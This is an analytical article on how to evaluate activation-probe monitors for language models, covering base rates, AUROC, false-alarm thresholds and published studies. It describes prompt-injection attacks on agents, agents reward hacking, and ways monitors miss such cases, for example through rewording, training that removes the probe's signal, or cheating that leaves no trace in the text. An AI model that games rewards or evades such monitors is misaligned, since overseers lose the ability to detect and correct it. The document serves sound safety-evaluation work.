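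When a probe is trained rather than computed by averaging, the researcher should retrain it for each set of permuted labels. Braun found that resampling the test examples while keeping the same probe gave false positives in up to 8.7% of simulations, compared with about 2% for retraining. Kazei also points out that comparing the best of 29 layers with the best of four text baselines slightly favours the probe, even if the activations contain no extra information.

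Noël's main design has only four models from one family, and one researcher chose all the wordings. In two further families, the correlations again ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, but most were positive. The reliability estimates varied from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families, so the exact figures are not a reliable guide to other models. The study also does not test whether models represent being tested. A model could recognise every test even if directions like these gave it inconsistent scores.

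### What each control excludes

The table gives the explanation that each control can exclude if the probe passes, and one that it leaves open.

| Control | Can exclude | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | The text features that the baseline uses | Text features that it misses, such as word order |
| Probe on the first layer | Individual words | Surface differences that are easier to read in later layers |
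| Predicting the confound | A confound that is absent from the activations or unrelated to the probe's scores | Confounds that nobody measured |
| Matched pairs | Everything that is the same within each pair | Anything else that changes along with the concept |
| Crossed design | The crossed factors | Other factors, such as the source of each combination |
| Placebo contrast | Differences that are also present in the placebo groups | Confounds that appear only with the concept |
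| Transfer test | Confounds found only in the training data | Confounds that the new data share |
| Misleading cues | Reliance on those cues alone | Partial reliance on them, or reliance on other cues |
| Permuted-label floor | Scores that arbitrary directions reach after the same choice of layer | Confounds that go together with the real labels |
| Several wordings | Results that depend on one choice of words | Confounds that all the wordings share |

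## What does a near-perfect score mean for a probe used as a detector?

A company that wants to catch misuse may not care whether its probe detects the concept or only something that accompanies it. Smoke alarms detect particles, and they work because fires nearly always produce those particles. Similarly, a probe that detects the phrasing of harmful requests is a good detector as long as harmful requests keep that phrasing and harmless ones don't use it.

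Suppose a probe for a concept $C$ reads a feature $F$. The probe catches a share $P(F \mid C)$ of the true cases and raises false alarms on a share $P(F \mid \text{not } C)$ of the rest. A test measures both shares. If they stay about the same in real use, the detector works, whatever $F$ is.

The shares are most likely to stay the same when the concept itself produces the feature. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that find personal information for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. A phone number needs the right format to be usable, so it hardly matters whether the probe detects the digits or some notion of privacy. Even so, among probes trained on synthetic data, those that used features from a sparse autoencoder worked much better on real data than the others.

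The shares are likely to change if the feature is linked to the concept only because of how researchers collected the data, as with the multiple-choice layout of benchmark questions. They can also change when users send new kinds of input, when an attacker rewords requests so that the probe misses them, or when the developer updates the model and its activations shift. Training the model to lower its probe score may remove the feature but leave the behaviour.

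### Rare cases and false alarms

Even a detector that performs as well in use as it did in testing can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests, and one request in 10,000 is an attack. The table shows the results for a million requests.

| Request | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

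Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or about 1 in 106. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, the same probe would be 97% accurate, and 99% of its flags would be correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests are attacks, the probe catches a share $t$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of harmless requests, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

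Even if the probe caught every attack in this example, only 1 flag in 101 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%.

Whether it is good enough that 1 in 106 flagged requests is an attack depends on what a flag does. If it blocks the user, the company blocks about 105 harmless requests for every attack it stops. If it only triggers a slower and more expensive check, the probe is useful, because the second check processes only about 1% of requests, and attacks are 94 times as common among those as among all requests.

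### Two detectors with the same AUROC

AUROC averages a probe's detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including many that no company would accept. Consider two probes tested on 20 attacks and 20 harmless requests. Probe A scores 19 attacks higher than every harmless request, but gives the remaining attack the lowest score. Probe B gives one harmless request the highest score, but scores every attack higher than the other 19. Each probe ranks 380 of the 400 pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.95.

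| False alarms allowed | Attacks caught by A | Attacks caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 19 | 0 |
| 1 of 20 | 19 | 20 |

In a larger test with the same proportions, probe A would catch 95% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and probe B would catch none.

Real detectors show milder versions of this. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with three language-model classifiers on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. The probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962 against 0.948 to 0.957, but all three language models did better at false-alarm rates below 10%. At the strictest threshold, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2% of the harmless ones, while the language model GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and flagged 0.27%. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, about 1 in 297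 of the probe's flags would be correct, compared with 1 in 44 of GLM's. The GLM figure is very uncertain because it is based on two false alarms.

The two measures can even move in opposite directions. In Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, probes learned to detect spam from one to ten spam emails. Adding many harmless emails to the training data raised the average AUROC on text messages by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points.

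*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a more extreme case. An AI agent read tool results containing an attacker's hidden instructions, and probes predicted whether the agent would follow them. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once.

Part of the explanation is that the AUROC was calculated over individual attempts, while the alarm rates were calculated over cases of ten attempts each. If a probe has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each of ten harmless attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per attempt, and this probe was evidently much weaker at that rate. Gao treats the test as too small because it had fewer than the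 planned minimum of 40 positive cases.

### What a test without errors can show

If a detector's true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest error rate that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound on an error rate when no errors are observed, a probe that makes no errors on 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests could still miss about 3% of attacks and flag about 3% of harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a 3% false-alarm rate would mean that only about 1 flag in 300 was correct, even if the probe caught every attack. To support a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000, a company would need to test the probe on about 30,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

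Gao uses the exact version of this rule to decide whether there are enough data to set a threshold. A limit of 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless examples, and a limit of 10% needs at least 29. One dataset had only 23, so Gao set no threshold for it, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

The examples have to be independent and resemble the requests the detector will receive. We learn much less from a hundred rewordings of one request than from a hundred different requests. In Gao's test on hidden instructions, two of the monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%.

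### Monitors in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini shows how much performance can vary between kinds of input. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on nine datasets, including prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same inputs. The first probe averages a linear score over all tokens. The second takes the highest value of a running average. The third, which they selected for further experiments, takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

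| Input | Average | Highest running average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.41% | 16.78% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Conversations about security | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Long prompts with code | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
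| Short prompts | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Conversations | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Long prompts with code | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 47.56% | 14.15% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks in long prompts, probably because the harmless code dilutes the signal. If 1,000 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 score 10 points higher than the rest, they raise the average by only about 0.01. Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, as with the repeated attempts in Gao's study.

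Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would still count as much as about 1,000 false alarms. They found that passing uncertain prompts, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

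The labels in this work describe what the user asked for. The main claim, that probes can detect harmful requests with little compute, can be true whether or not Gemini itself recognises an attack.

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI make a similar claim for their probe, which scores every token as an agent works. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out sessions and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. With the same thresholds, it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, so the false-alarm rate depended heavily on which harmless sessions they used. A language model had labelled the passages, and the researchers left out those it was unsure about, so the test may have been easier than real use.

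They also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Reflection AI's model. If the attacks that the probe flagged are counted as blocked, the success rate falls from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers had received no feedback from the probe, and it still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of 88 harmful goals.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, goes further and makes a claim about what models know. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies agents that satisfy a task's scoring without doing what the developer wanted, for instance by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire's researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from simple, synthetic code examples. They report that probes using this direction catch cases missed by monitors that read the agent's written reasoning, and that the probes generalize well beyond their training data.

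To find out what the direction means, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One is about computers designed to do well on speed tests, and another is about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. These texts are ordinary prose, which is good evidence that the direction does not just detect some quirk of the code examples.

A near-perfect score is weaker evidence that a model knows it is cheating. A direction that responds to text about cheating could also respond when an agent's own output mentions hidden tests, much as Apollo Research's deception probe seemed to respond partly to text about deception. The highest-scoring texts also don't show what else activates the direction more weakly. A detector of such text could still be a useful monitor, but it might miss an agent that cheats without any sign of it in the text.

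How often a probe's flags are correct also depends on how common the behavior is. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, across three open models and three benchmarks. If half of all runs involve cheating, and a probe catches 95% of them and flags 1% of honest runs, about 99% of its flags will be correct. If better training cut cheating to one run in 10,000, about 1 in 106 of the same probe's flags would be correct.

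### When detection is not evidence of inner knowledge

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested whether a monitor needs the activations the model produced when it acted. Each monitor was a small trained addition to a model. It read the model's stored activations and predicted whether a hint or a hidden instruction had changed the model's answer. Some monitors read activations from the original run, and others read activations that the same model produced when it later processed a copy of the conversation with different wording or formatting, or with an added system prompt.

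On the task with hints, monitors using the original activations had an average AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for those using reformatted copies. Across both tasks, the original activations improved on the best of the copies by at most 0.014. This advantage was consistent, and it was larger for examples where rewording the prompt changed the model's behaviour, so the original run seems to contain some extra information. But most of a high score came from information the model could reconstruct by rereading the conversation. A monitor can therefore predict behaviour very well without access to what the model computed when it chose its answer.

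To show that a monitor works, a company needs to measure the share of true cases the monitor catches at the threshold in use, and its false-alarm rate on a large, independent sample of ordinary traffic. The company also needs to estimate how common true cases are, test the probe on new kinds of input and against attackers who know about it, and retest it whenever the model changes. Comparing the probe with a text classifier shows whether the probe is worth using. None of this requires a theory of what the probe measures. Gao checked probes in four settings against similar standards, and none qualified as a valid alarm, although in two settings the activations improved prediction over what was visible in the text.

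To show that a model knows or intends something, researchers have to rule out other features that could produce the score, check that the labels reflect what the model believes, and show that changing the signal changes behaviour as expected if the model had that knowledge or intention. A thousand more test examples from the same sources would narrow the error bars on a monitor's performance but would not help meet these three requirements.

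The two questions are hardest to separate when there are few or no real cases to test on. A company can collect thousands of attacks by users, but it may have only a few confirmed examples of a model deliberately deceiving its developers, or none. It then has to estimate the probe's catch rate from artificial examples, such as models that researchers told to lie. That estimate applies to real deception only if the probe detects something that the real and artificial cases share, so here even the practical question requires evidence about what the probe detects.
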